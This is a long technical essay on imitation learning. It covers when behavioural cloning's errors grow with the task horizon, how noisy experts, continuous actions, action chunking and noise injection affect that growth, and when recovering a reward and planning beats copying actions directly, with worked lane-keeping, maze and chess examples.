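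The value of ρ is also the same whether the expert or the clone is driving, because their runs are identical up to the first disagreement. The expert's recordings are therefore a fair sample for estimating ρ, even though they contain none of the states that the clone reaches after a mistake.

Suppose the learner has 200 demonstrations and 1,000 deterministic candidate policies, one of which is the expert's. A candidate that disagrees with the expert in more than 5% of runs has less than a 0.95²⁰⁰ chance, or about 0.000035, of matching all 200 demonstrations. The chance that any such candidate matches them all is therefore at most about 3.5%. So with probability of at least about 96.5%, any candidate that fits every demonstration disagrees with the expert in no more than 5% of runs, and loses no more than 5% of the maximum score. This bound does not depend on the length of the run.

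Log loss extends the argument to policies that output probabilities. Minimising it is maximum likelihood for whole trajectories, so standard statistical results limit the distance between the clone's distribution of trajectories, p, and the expert's, q. The distance in question is the squared *Hellinger distance*,

D² = ∫ (√p − √q)².

With probability at least 1 − δ, it is at most 2 log(|Π|/δ)/n, however long the runs are. For a deterministic expert, ρ is at most 4D², which leads to

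loss ≤ 8R log(2|Π|/δ)/n.

The car by the ditch is consistent with this. With ε fixed at 0.001, it still loses 368 points in 1,000 steps. But longer demonstrations make such a policy easier to rule out, because it goes wrong in about 10% of 100-step runs and 63% of 1,000-step runs. The classical bound combines two worst cases that can't occur together. The error rate can stay high despite many long demonstrations only if the mistakes are bunched into a few runs, but the loss can reach εH² only if they are spread over many.

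### When length matters again

The table shows how the guarantee for log-loss cloning changes with the length of the run, for a deterministic expert and a fixed number of demonstrations.

| | Same parameters at every time step | Separate parameters for each time step |
|---|---|---|
| Total reward has a fixed limit | no growth with H | proportional to H |
| Up to one point at every step | proportional to H | proportional to H² |

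The first row applies to a robot that earns one point for finishing its task, and the second to a car that earns a point for every time step it stays on the road. Almost all cloned policies belong in the left-hand column because they use the same network at every step.

The right-hand column explains an apparent conflict with earlier work. Rajaraman and colleagues proved that no method can guarantee a loss below about |S|H²/N, where |S| is the number of states and N the number of runs, even if the learner can query the expert in every state it visits. Their policies use a separate lookup table for each time step, so what the expert does in a state at step 3 gives no information about what it does in the same state at step 4. The number of possible policies grows exponentially with H, so log|Π| is proportional to H. Putting this into Foster and colleagues' formula gives H² again.

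Using a known model of how states follow from actions, Rajaraman and colleagues lower the bound on the loss for such tables to |S|H^(3/2)/N. For 10 states (|S|), 100 steps (H) and 10,000 demonstrations (N), the bound falls from ten points to one, ignoring constants.

If mistakes are recoverable, querying the expert also helps with separate parameters. With shared parameters, Foster and colleagues prove that no interactive method can improve on cloning for every set of policies, even when μ is 1. Querying the expert can still help a great deal in particular cases. In one of their examples, the expert's first move follows a very complicated pattern, but the second move corrects for the first. Cloning has to learn the complicated pattern, while DAgger can make a poor first move and learn the correction. In another example, the learner can find out which of two experts it is copying by deliberately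 going to a state that the expert never visits, so it needs very few runs. They admit that both examples are somewhat contrived.

In the experiments, an expert network generated the demonstrations and a new network of the same design learned from them, so the learner could always represent the expert's policy. For a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, the loss hardly changed as the runs got longer. But when a language model had to close a string of nested brackets in the right order, longer strings led to larger losses. Longer strings also required a more complex expert network, which corresponds to a larger log|Π|.

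*Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training* (2026) makes the same point more generally. Two policies may agree on every short history and differ on longer ones, so extending the demonstrations increases the number of policies the learner has to tell apart. A bound in which H doesn't appear explicitly can therefore still depend on it through log|Π|.

The guarantee also requires the set of policies to include the expert's. If the best available policy still disagrees with the expert on a fraction ε of steps, cloning that minimises the number of wrong actions can again lose about RHε, and more demonstrations don't help. This mismatch may be common in robotics, where the human sees things that the camera doesn't record. Foster and colleagues keep the bound free of H only by assuming that some available policy produces nearly the same distribution of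 whole trajectories as the expert. *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes later work on a different estimator for this case, whose guarantee depends on the Hellinger distance between the available policies and the expert.

Experts who choose at random are also harder to copy. With one point per step, the worst-case loss is about H√(log|Π|/n), so keeping the loss the same on a run ten times as long takes 100 times as many demonstrations, compared with ten times as many for a deterministic expert. The bound is lower when the expert's random choices have little effect on the total reward.

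### Experts who slip

So far the clone has only had to do as well as the expert in the recordings. Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, consider an expert who sometimes slips, and ask what it takes to do as well as the same expert without the slips. At each step, the expert follows a good policy π_E with probability 1 − η, and with probability η takes an action from some noise distribution ν:

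π_η = (1 − η)π_E + ην.

Chambers and Michie's pole-balancing program dealt with the expert's slips by taking the majority decision in each compartment. That works if the expert visits every compartment often. In a long task, a slip can change everything that follows, and then hardly any recordings show the end of a good run. If an expert slips on 5% of steps, only about 6 in 1,000 demonstrations of 100 steps contain no slips. For demonstrations of 200 steps, the proportion is about 1 in 28,000.

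Sriraman and colleagues prove that cloning from fixed recordings cannot avoid this problem, even if the learner knows η and ν and corrects for them. In the worst case, the number of demonstrations needed grows in proportion to (1 − η)^(−H). With slips on 5% of steps, doubling the run from 100 to 200 steps multiplies that number by about 170.

If the learner acts and the expert only labels the states it reaches, a slip produces one wrong label and doesn't affect the rest of the run. For this setting, Sriraman and colleagues propose NAIL, an algorithm whose required number of runs grows at most with the square of the run length H. If the expert would be deterministic without slips, and the slips are neither too frequent nor too concentrated on one wrong action, a second algorithm needs a number of runs that doesn't depend on H, and it doesn't need the expert's noise level as an input.

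For language models, the interactive approach is called *on-policy distillation*. A student model writes an answer, and a teacher model gives its own probabilities for each token in that answer. Training then brings the student's probabilities closer to the teacher's. Sriraman and colleagues use the same method, except that the student always writes its most probable token, as it will when in use, instead of sampling.

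The first test of the modified method was adding 31 numbers modulo 7, with the intermediate steps written out. With a perfect teacher, most methods worked, and ordinary cloning learned fastest. In a second test, each of the teacher's tokens was corrupted with a probability of 20% until the first error, and everything after that was random. The modified method still reached perfect accuracy, while cloning and standard on-policy distillation had learned nothing after more than a million interactions.

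The second test used school mathematics problems, with a teacher of about a billion parameters and a student about a quarter of that size. The teacher solved 60% of the problems at its normal sampling setting, and all the interactive methods clearly beat cloning there. At a setting so random that the teacher solved none, only one of the two versions of the modified method learned anything.

These results are good evidence that noisy experts are a problem for cloning, but weaker evidence that noise explains why on-policy distillation usually works better in practice. Standard on-policy distillation failed whenever the noise was strong. In the mathematics test, it beat cloning when the teacher was less noisy, but the student was also smaller than the teacher and may not have been able to represent the teacher's policy.

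### Continuous actions never match exactly

All these guarantees depend on how often the clone takes exactly the same action as the expert. In the lane example, the clone's gain of −0.517 gives the same command as the expert's −0.5 only at the centre of the lane. Every run therefore contains a disagreement, so ρ is 1 and the guarantee is worthless, even though the clone stays within about three centimetres of the expert's path.

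*The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) shows that this problem is general. A learner given n exact samples of a smooth rule can reduce its average error to about 1/n, but must still expect some error at every new input. For continuous actions, performance depends on whether small errors shrink or grow.

Suppose the road slopes away on both sides of the centre, so that a car's offset grows by a fifth at each step unless the driver steers:

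x′ = 1.2x + u.

The expert steers by u = −0.7x, which halves the offset each step. But if the expert never leaves the centre during the demonstrations, a clone that always outputs zero fits them perfectly. With this clone, an error of 0.01 metres grows by 20% each step, reaching about 2.4 metres after 30 steps.

A clone can make a stable machine unstable. Suppose the road slopes towards the centre, so that x′ = 0.8x + u. The offset x then shrinks when nobody steers, and the machine is *open-loop stable*. But the demonstrations from the centre also fit a clone with a gain of 0.4, which steers away from the centre and again makes the offset grow 1.2-fold per step.

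### Two machines that look the same

A cautious learner could avoid this by steering less. Simchowitz and colleagues construct a case where this doesn't work, because copying the expert removes what keeps the machine stable. Their proof uses two machines that respond differently but produce identical demonstrations. The state is two numbers, x and y, and the policy can add a command to each. The table shows one version of the two machines.

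| | Machine A | Machine B |
|---|---|---|
| Next x, before the command | 1.4x + 0.6y | −0.9x + 0.6y |
| Next y, before the command | −0.6x + 0.2y | 0.2y |
| Gains on x that stop it growing | −2.4 to −0.4 | −0.1 to 1.9 |

Both machines settle to zero without any commands. In machine A, x would grow on its own, but it changes y, which in turn brings x back to zero.

Half of the demonstrations start with x = 0. The expert's command for x is then −0.6y, which cancels the effect of y on x, so x stays at zero while y falls to a fifth of its value at each step. These recordings are the same for both machines. A clone that matches them has to output −0.6y, which cancels the effect of y that was restraining x in machine A. The clone then needs a gain on x as well, but the recordings contain no information about that gain.

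No gain is safe for both machines, because the two ranges in the table don't overlap. The best compromise is −0.25, which makes any error in x grow by 15% per step on either machine. The errors come from the other half of the demonstrations, which start where the expert follows a more complicated rule. The clone can't learn this rule exactly from a finite number of examples, so it arrives with x slightly different from zero.

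From such pairs, Simchowitz and colleagues prove a lower bound. There are tasks in which both the machine alone and the machine under the expert's control are stable, and yet the loss in rollouts is at least proportional to

1.05^H × the prediction error on the expert's states,

up to a ceiling. The factor is about 130 for 100 steps and 17,000 for 200. The bound applies to every method that learns only from the recordings and returns a "simple" policy, meaning one that has no memory, responds smoothly to the state, and adds at most random noise that is the same in every state. It therefore covers inverse reinforcement learning without trial runs, and even methods that know the reward. A learner that knew which machine it had could choose a safe gain.

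If the machine is unstable without control, the factor can be as large as 2^H, which is about a billion after 30 steps. This bound holds for any kind of policy if the state has enough dimensions, so a better network or loss function does not help in the worst case.

### Policies and data that avoid the worst case

Exponential growth is the worst case, and growth is probably slower in most tasks. Foster and colleagues used a walking robot with continuous actions, but the cloned policy's loss hardly depended on the length of the run.

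Better data removes the problem even for unstable machines. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that the loss of ordinary cloning grows only in proportion to H if the expert's states are spread smoothly enough in every direction. In the example with two machines, a single demonstration that started with x away from zero would show which gain the expert used.

When the machine is stable, more complicated policies can also help. Simchowitz and colleagues illustrate this with a simpler puzzle, in which the offset follows either x′ = 1.2x + u or x′ = −1.2x + u and the policy doesn't know which. Any fixed gain makes the offset grow at least 1.2-fold per step in one of the two cases, but other policies can bring it to zero:

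- A policy with a clock outputs −1.2x at the first step and +1.2x at the second. One of these commands cancels the offset exactly, and after that it stays at zero.
- A random policy chooses between the same two commands by tossing a coin. At every step it has an even chance of cancelling the offset for good, so after ten steps it has failed in only one run in about a thousand. In those rare runs the offset is huge.
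- A policy that isn't smooth switches between the two commands according to the size of the offset. A wrong choice makes the offset larger, which moves it into a band where the policy makes the other choice.

A policy with memory can also infer the sign from the effect of its last command. A policy can therefore benefit from being more complicated than the expert it copies, although a network trained on demonstrations won't necessarily learn such tricks. This benefit may be another reason for the success of diffusion policies, whose randomness can vary with the state. But that explanation doesn't fit Pan and colleagues' benchmarks well, because their flow policies worked just as well from fixed starting noise.

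Simchowitz and colleagues also simulated a four-dimensional version of the hard task, with 8,192 demonstrations and rollouts of up to 32 steps. The expert always kept one coordinate at zero, so the researchers measured how far that coordinate drifted under each policy. As training continued, the squared-loss regression policy's validation loss fell while its drift in rollouts increased. A diffusion policy that predicted one action at a time drifted less, and executing chunks of four or eight actions reduced the drift further. Random commands caused larger errors at first, but these didn't build up, and random commands eventually did better than all the learned policies. The task was designed to be hard, so the ranking may not hold for ordinary tasks.

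Cao and Xie's H² bound for binned actions depends on an unusually strict smoothness condition. They show that the weaker, more familiar condition that nearby states lead to nearby actions still allows exponential growth.

### Why chunks stop errors from growing

Action chunks help partly because demonstrations can contain pauses. Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025) prove in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* that chunks can also help when the expert never pauses and the policy sees the complete state.

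Take the road that slopes towards the centre, x′ = 0.8x + u, and the clone with the wrong gain of 0.4. Suppose the clone predicts a chunk of actions as if its offset were going to shrink by a fifth at each step, as in a normal run. From an offset x, it predicts 0.4x, 0.32x, 0.256x and so on. After it has executed ℓ of these, the offset has changed by a factor of

0.8^(ℓ−1) × (0.8 + 0.4ℓ).

The table shows what happens to an initial error of 0.01 metres.

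| Actions executed before looking again | Change in the error per chunk | Error after 30 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | × 1.20 | 2.4 m |
| 3 | × 1.28 | 0.12 m |
| 5 | × 1.15 | 0.023 m |
| 10 | × 0.64 | 0.003 m |

Each time the cloned policy observes the road, it steers in the direction that increases its error. With longer chunks of actions it observes the road less often, and between observations the slope of the road brings the car back. With chunks of seven or more actions, the error shrinks.

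Zhang and colleagues prove this in general for open-loop stable machines. If the chunks are long enough, the squared error summed over a whole rollout is at most a constant times the prediction error on the expert's states, and the constant doesn't depend on H. The required length grows only logarithmically with the quantities that describe the machine's stability, so fairly short chunks can be enough. They assume that the policy would be stable if the run went as it predicts, but ordinary training doesn't enforce this.

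Robot arms often meet the stability condition, because low-level controllers pull them towards the policy's target positions. Zhang and colleagues tested their theory on Tool Hang, using demonstrations from a trained, deterministic expert and giving the policies exact states. Executing slightly longer chunks greatly increased the success rate. Predicting longer chunks but executing only the first action had much less effect, as the theory predicts.

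This appears to conflict with Zeng and colleagues' finding that executing one action at a time works best when the expert's actions depend only on what the policy can observe. The two groups used different policies and data, and it isn't clear which difference matters.

Executing actions in chunks does harm when the dynamics aren't open-loop stable. On the road that slopes away from the centre, if the clone acts for ten steps without a new observation, an error grows sixfold before it can respond. Zhang and colleagues found that chunking was disastrous on HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner whose dynamics also lack this stability.

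### What noise in the demonstrations can guarantee

Since no policy or training method can rule out exponential growth in error on unstable machines, the demonstrations have to change. Zhang and colleagues prove that noise injection in some of them is enough. If the expert can stabilise the machine, and the expert, the clone and the dynamics are smooth, the clone's error over a run is at most proportional to H times its prediction error on the mixture of clean and noisy demonstrations.

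The noise doesn't have to push the machine in every possible direction, because a clone's mistakes affect the machine only through its commands, and noise in the commands pushes the state in the same directions. Errors grow fastest in the directions in which the noise pushes the state furthest, so the recordings contain the most corrections where the clone needs them most.

Some demonstrations should be recorded without added noise. In a nonlinear system, random disturbances can shift the average path away from the expert's normal one. A clone trained only on noisy runs can then have an error that no amount of data removes. If half the runs are noise-free, the engineer can use stronger noise in the others, up to a limit set by how smooth the system is.

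*DART* adapts the noise to the clone, whereas Zhang and colleagues use a fixed amount and record all the demonstrations before training begins. On HalfCheetah, this worked about as well as *DART* and DAgger. The share of clean runs made little difference once there were enough noisy ones, but training on the disturbed commands instead of the intended ones was catastrophic. Zhang and colleagues caution that equal noise in all directions may not suit highly dexterous tasks.

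## When a direct mapping is the simplest description of a behaviour

The guarantees for cloning weaken as the number of candidate policies grows, so a behaviour with a short description should be easier to learn. A goal and a planner can sometimes describe a behaviour much more briefly than a direct mapping from states to actions. Osa and colleagues recommend cloning when the direct mapping is the most compact description. When the behaviour requires deliberating many steps ahead, they recommend recovering a cost function (a reward function with its sign reversed) and using a planner to minimise it.

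Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell took a stronger position in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), calling the reward function, rather than the policy, "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task" (quoted in The Gradient's *Learning from humans*). The fuller quotation in Sokolov's 2018 lecture slides shows that they presented this as a presupposition of reinforcement learning, not as a result. Course slides from the University of Toronto apply the same view to cloning. They say that it assumes a simple policy, although policies are typically very complex and rewards are often fairly short.

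Bagnell (2015), in *An Invitation to Imitation*, gives a practical reason to learn costs. Robots often already have planners that look far ahead, while a learned policy that only reacts to the present tends to be short-sighted. But a planner needs a cost for every situation, and writing these costs by hand is slow.

The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because Ng and Russell were describing a task, whereas an imitator has to produce behaviour. To get behaviour from a reward, the imitator also needs a model of the dynamics and a planner, so the length of the description has to include both.

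### Why a short description needs less data

A description of b bits picks out one of 2^b possible policies. The argument that used 200 demonstrations to choose among 1,000 candidates also works for larger sets. Under the same assumptions, to be 95% sure of disagreeing with the expert in no more than 5% of runs, it is enough to have

n = (b ln 2 + ln 20)/0.0513

demonstrations, where 0.0513 is −ln 0.95. That is about 150 demonstrations for a 7-bit description, 2,800 for 200 bits and 270,000 for 20,000 bits.

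These numbers are sufficient but not always necessary, because one demonstration can determine many bits at once. Still, Zhu, Huang and Russell (2023) explain in *On Representation Complexity of Model-based and Model-free Reinforcement Learning* that learning a complicated function usually requires a larger set of candidates, and choosing from a larger set takes more data.

### A lane-keeper with new steering

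In the lane example, the gain of −0.5 takes one number to describe. So does the matching reward, −(x² + 2u²), because only the ratio of its two weights matters. But the planner also needs the dynamics, so the direct mapping is the shorter description.

The reward becomes useful if the steering changes. Suppose each command now has b times its old effect, so that x′ = x + bu. If the total future penalty from offset x is Px², the best command minimises x² + 2u² + P(x + bu)², which gives

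gain = −bP/(2 + b²P), where b²P² − b²P − 2 = 0.

The table compares a clone that keeps its old gain with a planner that knows the new value of b. Each penalty is the total for a car that starts one metre from the centre.

| Effect of steering | Clone's gain | Replanned gain | Clone's penalty | Planner's penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half | −0.5 | −0.59 | 3.43 | 3.37 |
| Normal | −0.5 | −0.5 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
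| Double | −0.5 | −0.37 | 1.50 | 1.37 |
| Four times | −0.5 | −0.22 | grows forever | 1.11 |

When the steering loses half its effect, replanning changes the gain noticeably but lowers the penalty by less than 2%. When the steering is four times as strong, the clone overshoots the centre by exactly as much as it was off, so the car swings from side to side forever. The reward therefore transfers better, but the advantage may be negligible until the machine has changed a lot.

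The planner also needs an equation for the changed steering. If it still uses the old one, it computes a gain of −0.5 and drives exactly like the clone.

### A maze with many goals

Suppose a robot has to find its way through a maze of 10 × 10 squares, moving up, down, left or right. A direct mapping for one goal is a table with one move for each square. Each move takes 2 bits, so the table takes 200 bits. A table that covers every possible goal takes 100 times as much, or 20,000 bits.

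Naming a goal takes less than 7 bits, since 2⁷ is 128. The robot also needs a map. There are 180 places between neighbouring squares where a wall could stand, so 180 bits are enough. Finally, it needs a program that searches the map for the shortest path. Suppose this program takes 2,000 bits.

For a single goal, the table takes 200 bits, much less than the 2,180 bits for a planner made up of the map and the search program. Each further goal needs another 200-bit table, but the planner stays the same size if each run's goal comes with the task, as when a passenger types a destination into a car. The planner is therefore the shorter description once there are eleven or more goals, and with all 100 goals it is about nine times shorter than the tables.

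The planner also learns more from each demonstration. If the expert stops at the goal, a planner with a map can locate the goal from one run and then find a path to it from any square. From the same run, a table-based clone learns only the moves along the expert's path. If someone later builds a wall, the map changes by one bit, while the tables may need new moves in many squares for many goals.

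### The same task without walls

But without the walls, a very short direct rule is enough. The robot moves sideways until it is in the goal's column, then up or down until it reaches the goal. The rule needs only the positions of the robot and the goal, a few comparisons and no search, and it works for every goal on a grid of any size. A lookup table for the same behaviour would still take 20,000 bits, because it stores each case separately.

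How compact a behaviour is therefore depends on both the functions the learner can use and the inputs it receives. Suppose the robot in the walled maze had a sensor that gave the walking distance to the goal from each neighbouring square. The direct rule would again be short, because the robot would only have to move to the accessible neighbour with the smallest distance. But something has to compute those distances, which is most of the work of planning. An engineer who chooses good features can make a policy look simple by moving the planning into its inputs.

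Rewards depend on features in the same way. The four-legged robot's footstep reward was a function of terrain features and would be much harder to write in terms of raw pixels. In manipulation tasks, it is often unclear which features of a scene matter.

### Simple rules with complicated policies

Several theorists have asked whether a problem with simple dynamics and a simple reward can require a complicated policy. Dong, Luo and Ma (2019) construct one that does in *On the Expressivity of Neural Networks for Deep Reinforcement Learning*. Each step of delay multiplies a reward's weight by a *discount factor* γ < 1, so only about the next H = 1/(1 − γ) steps matter much.

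The state is a number s between 0 and 1, and there are two actions. Action 0 doubles s and drops the whole-number part. Action 1 doubles s, adds 2^(−H), and then drops the whole-number part. The robot earns one point whenever s is at least one half and loses a small amount whenever it uses action 1. For each action, the graph of the next state plotted against s has at most three straight pieces.

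With H = 4 and s = 0.10110 in binary, doubling s moves every digit one place to the left and drops the first, giving 0.0110. Action 1 then adds one sixteenth, which turns the fourth digit into a 1 and gives 0.0111. A 1 in the first place earns a point, and this new 1 gets there three steps later. The best policy is therefore to use action 1 exactly when the fifth digit of s is 0. For general H, the choice depends on digit H + 1.

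As s goes from 0 to 1, that digit keeps switching, so the optimal policy has 2^(H+1) pieces. For H = 20, this is about two million, although the dynamics still have at most three pieces per action. Simplifying the policy doesn't help much. Dong and colleagues prove that any policy made of straight pieces needs at least on the order of

e^(cH)/H

pieces to earn 92% of the best possible reward, where c is a positive constant. As a consequence, no neural network with a fixed number of layers can come close to the best reward unless its width grows faster than any polynomial in H.

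The optimal policy depends on only one binary digit of s, so this is weaker support for planning than it seems. If the learner received the digits of s as separate inputs, it could ignore all but one of them. As in the maze without walls, the direct rule is very short given the right inputs.

Dong and colleagues also generated 1,000 random problems with a horizon of 10 and at most four pieces in the dynamics. The optimal policy had more than 100 pieces in 8.6% of them. When they designed the random dynamics to fluctuate more, 68.7% had policies with more than 1,000 pieces. Simple dynamics can therefore produce complicated policies without special construction, but in the fully random problems they usually didn't.

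A policy can be simpler than a model of the dynamics when the dynamics include something that is hard to predict and irrelevant to the reward. For example, a driver can stay in the lane without knowing how the leaves on the trees will move, but a full model of the camera images would have to predict that movement, which would make it far more complicated than the policy.

### Easy moves and hard values

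Zhu and colleagues measure complexity with logic circuits instead of straight pieces. A function belongs to the class AC⁰ if circuits of AND, OR and NOT gates can compute it with a fixed number of layers and a number of gates that grows at most polynomially with the length of the input. Each AND or OR gate can have any number of inputs.

Zhu and colleagues' introductory example works like a row of lamps. Each move flips two of them, and the aim is to turn them all off. The rules and the reward are in AC⁰. But the lamps can all be turned off exactly when an even number are lit, and AC⁰ circuits can't determine this for rows of every length. The *optimal value function*, which gives the highest total reward available after each action, is therefore not in AC⁰. They prove the same separation for a broader family of problems, without unproved assumptions.

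This result matters for methods that learn values, but much less for behavioural cloning. In the lamp puzzle, a good policy is to flip any two lit lamps. This rule is easy to compute and copy, and a clone can follow it without predicting whether it will succeed.

*Rethinking Model-based, Policy-based, and Value-based Reinforcement Learning* (Feng and Zhong, 2023) treats policies separately. In one of its problems, the player receives a logical formula with n variables and can either give up immediately for half a point or set each variable to true or false. The player earns one point if those values make the formula true, and nothing otherwise.

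The rules are again in AC⁰, but the best first move depends on whether any setting of the variables makes the formula true, which is the NP-complete problem 3-SAT. Computing the optimal policy and its value is therefore also NP-complete. In a second family of problems, the player works through the gates of a logic circuit and earns points if the circuit outputs 1. Here the optimal policy is in AC⁰ too, but computing the optimal value is P-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems solvable in polynomial time.

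To apply these results to neural networks, Feng and Zhong need assumptions about a larger class, TC⁰, which adds gates that take a majority vote. They consider networks with a fixed number of layers, polynomial width and limited numerical precision.

| Problem | Simple to represent | Not simple to represent | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling s (Dong and colleagues) | dynamics | policy and value, using straight pieces | none |
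| Lamps and a broader family (Zhu and colleagues) | dynamics and reward | value, using AC⁰ circuits | none |
| Formulas (Feng and Zhong) | dynamics and reward | policy and value, using the networks described | TC⁰ ≠ NP |
| Circuits (Feng and Zhong) | dynamics, reward and policy | value, using the networks described | TC⁰ ≠ P |

Both assumptions are widely believed. Feng and Zhong also point out that fixed-depth networks can take majority votes. The broader family that Zhu and colleagues studied therefore doesn't show a gap for such networks, though it does for AC⁰ circuits.

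Only the first and third rows count against representing a policy directly, and the third has limited relevance to imitation. To demonstrate the best first move for large, difficult formulas, an expert has to solve 3-SAT first. People who give demonstrations can't do this reliably, so the learner has to copy whatever procedure the expert uses, including its mistakes and shortcuts. That procedure may be much simpler than the optimal policy. A planner has a short description of the formula problem, but it also has to solve 3-SAT every time it acts.

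Feng and Zhong also measured how well networks of various sizes could fit data from four simulated machines, including a humanoid. In every test, the dynamics and reward were easiest to fit, followed by the policy and then the value function. The ranking is only suggestive because it compares prediction errors rather than performance. Predicting the next state may be easier partly because a body moves only a little in one time step, so copying the current position gives a good guess.

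### Many rewards explain the same behaviour

Ng and Russell also identify a serious difficulty with their approach, which they call *degeneracy*. Any observed policy is optimal under many reward functions. A reward of zero everywhere always works, because it makes every policy equally good. So does a reward that gives one point for each action the expert would take and nothing for any other. This second reward only restates the policy, so in the maze it takes 200 bits to describe, and if someone builds a wall across the expert's path, it still rewards the robot for walking into the wall.

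To get a short, transferable description, the learner therefore has to choose the right reward, not just recover some reward. Ng and Russell suggest picking a reward that makes the expert's policy beat the alternatives by as much as possible, and The Gradient describes the penalty they add to favour simpler rewards. Both preferences are sensible, but the demonstrations don't show that the expert's actual reward satisfies them.

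Even very simple rewards can be impossible to tell apart. In the lane example, suppose a patient driver cares equally about all future steps and gives steering a weight of 2. An impatient driver has a discount factor of 0.5, so each step counts half as much as the one before, and gives steering a weight of 2/3. For both drivers, the best gain in the original car is exactly −0.5.

Demonstrations in that car cannot distinguish the two drivers, however many there are. But when the steering loses half its effect, the patient driver should steer harder, with a gain of −0.59, and the impatient one should steer more gently, with a gain of about −0.47. A learner that recovers the wrong driver's reward changes the gain in the wrong direction and does worse than the clone, which keeps its gain at −0.5. Demonstrations in a second car with different steering would distinguish the two drivers.

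Inverse reinforcement learning usually avoids this problem by treating the discount factor and the way the expert chooses actions as known. AIhub's *Understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning* (2023) explains that the method depends on assuming such a link between reward and behaviour. That link may not exist. Someone who walks through a maze with one hand on the wall follows a short, direct rule but often takes long detours. A learner that assumes the walker is taking the shortest path to some goal may find no goal that fits the route.

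The ambiguity matters much less if the robot only has to do the same task in the same conditions. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that their algorithm can perform nearly as well as the expert, as measured by the expert's unknown reward, without recovering that reward. But this is also the setting where cloning least needs a reward. Osa and colleagues note that cloning and inverse reinforcement learning can be equivalent under certain assumptions, because both match how often the expert visits each state and takes each action.

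In new conditions, it helps to keep track of uncertainty about the reward. Ramachandran and Amir do this by computing a probability distribution over reward functions instead of choosing one. If the same action is best under all the likely rewards, the robot can take it with some confidence. If the best action depends on the reward, as it does with the two drivers, an engineer knows that the demonstrations aren't enough to determine what the robot should do. The method takes the dynamics as given, so it doesn't account for errors in the model of the machine.

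### Planning takes time, and networks can store the results

Counting bits leaves out the time a planner needs to act. Dong and colleagues show how storage trades off against computation in the problem with binary digits. If a robot plans k steps ahead and uses a stored function to estimate the rewards after that, the function needs only 2^(H−k+1) pieces for the robot to act optimally. Each extra step of planning halves the number of pieces but doubles the number of action sequences that a simple planner has to try.

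For H = 20, planning ten steps ahead reduces the stored function from about two million pieces to 2,048, but the planner has to check about a thousand sequences before every action. Better search methods concentrate on promising sequences, but they may miss the best one. A robot that chooses 50 actions a second has at most 20 milliseconds for each search, unless it executes several actions from the same plan.

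Storage, by contrast, is plentiful. The tables for all 100 goals in the maze take 20,000 bits, or 2.5 kilobytes, while a network with a billion 16-bit parameters takes 2 gigabytes. Dong and colleagues searched realistic simulated tasks, including one in which a robot hand turns a cube, for a value function too complicated for a large network to represent, and found none. In these tasks, adding a planner let the robot learn from less data, but it made no difference once the network had trained on enough. They suggest that the size of a network's weights may be a better measure of complexity than the number of units.

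An engineer can also use a slow planner as the expert. The planner solves many examples before the robot is in use, and a network learns to predict its actions, as chess networks that play without search do. The network then acts quickly, even though the planner has the shorter description. This works because a planner can easily produce millions of demonstrations, far more than a person could by guiding a robot arm by hand. A long direct description is therefore a serious disadvantage mainly when demonstrations are hard to collect.

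### Questions for choosing a method

A single robot can use both approaches, and Gammelli and colleagues note that such combinations are often useful. A household robot might plan its route between rooms and use a cloned policy to open the doors. An engineer can therefore ask these questions about each part of a task separately:

1. Do the recordings contain actions? If not, and nobody can infer them, recovering the expert's goal may be the only option. Osa and colleagues recommend it in such cases even if the policy would have been the shorter description.
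2. How many goals will there be, and do they follow a pattern? One fixed goal favours cloning, and so does a simple rule that covers every goal. Many goals with obstacles in between favour a planner.
3. What will change after training? A recovered reward is most useful if the map or the machine will change and the robot will have an accurate model of the new conditions.
4. Which features make the reward simple? If nobody can name them, learning the reward may be harder than learning the actions.
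5. Do different plausible rewards lead to the same action in the new conditions? If not, the expert needs to give demonstrations in those conditions, which a clone could also learn from.
6. Can the planner finish in time? If it can't, it may still be fast enough to produce training data for a clone.
7. What does another demonstration cost? If demonstrations are cheap, even a very long direct mapping may be practical to learn.

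## Measured comparisons with planning and recovered rewards

If short descriptions are easier to learn, learning a goal and planning towards it should beat learning a direct mapping from states to actions at chess or at choosing a route across a city. Cloning should do well at tasks such as walking, where the right action follows fairly directly from the state. Few experiments test this in isolation. A method that uses a reward usually also gets something that cloning doesn't, such as the rules of a game, a map or millions of practice steps, so it is hard to say what made the difference. Piot, Geist and Pietquin (2013), in *Learning from Demonstrations*, compared inverse reinforcement learning with imitation by classification and asked whether estimating a reward is worth it. They found that the literature had hardly addressed the question, and they answered it only in part. Later studies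 are much larger, but most still change several things at once.

### Chess without search

The best move in chess can depend on a long sequence of replies. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) tested how much of a chess engine's search a network can store. They took the positions from 10 million human games and used the engine Stockfish 16 to estimate the chance of winning after every legal move. This produced 15.3 billion values and took the equivalent of about 8,864 days of computing on one machine.

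They then trained three kinds of network. A clone predicts Stockfish's best move. An action-value network predicts the chance of winning after a given move, so the player scores every legal move and plays the one with the highest score. A state-value network predicts the chance of winning from a given position, so the player scores the position after each legal move and plays the move that leaves the opponent with the lowest chance of winning. None of them searches more than one move ahead.

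The table shows results for small networks. The last two columns give each network's lead over the clone in Elo points, the usual unit for chess ratings.

| Target | Puzzles solved | Lead, same games | Lead, same number of examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action value | 83.3% | 492 | 252 |
| State value | 77.5% | 257 | 264 |
| Best move (cloning) | 65.7% | 0 | 0 |

A position has about 30 legal moves, so the same games give the action-value network about 30 times as many examples as the other value network or the clone. When each network trains on 40 million examples, the two value networks play equally well, but the clone is still about 250 Elo points behind. A player with a 250-point Elo lead scores about 80% of the available game points.

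The clone probably does worse because its labels contain less information. Suppose one move wins 71% of the time, another wins 70%, and a third gives away the queen and wins 5%. The clone's label records only which move is best, so the other two count as equally wrong in training, while the value labels record how good each move is. Ruoss and colleagues suspect that a clone trained on the engine's preferences over all the moves would close most of the gap, but they didn't test this.

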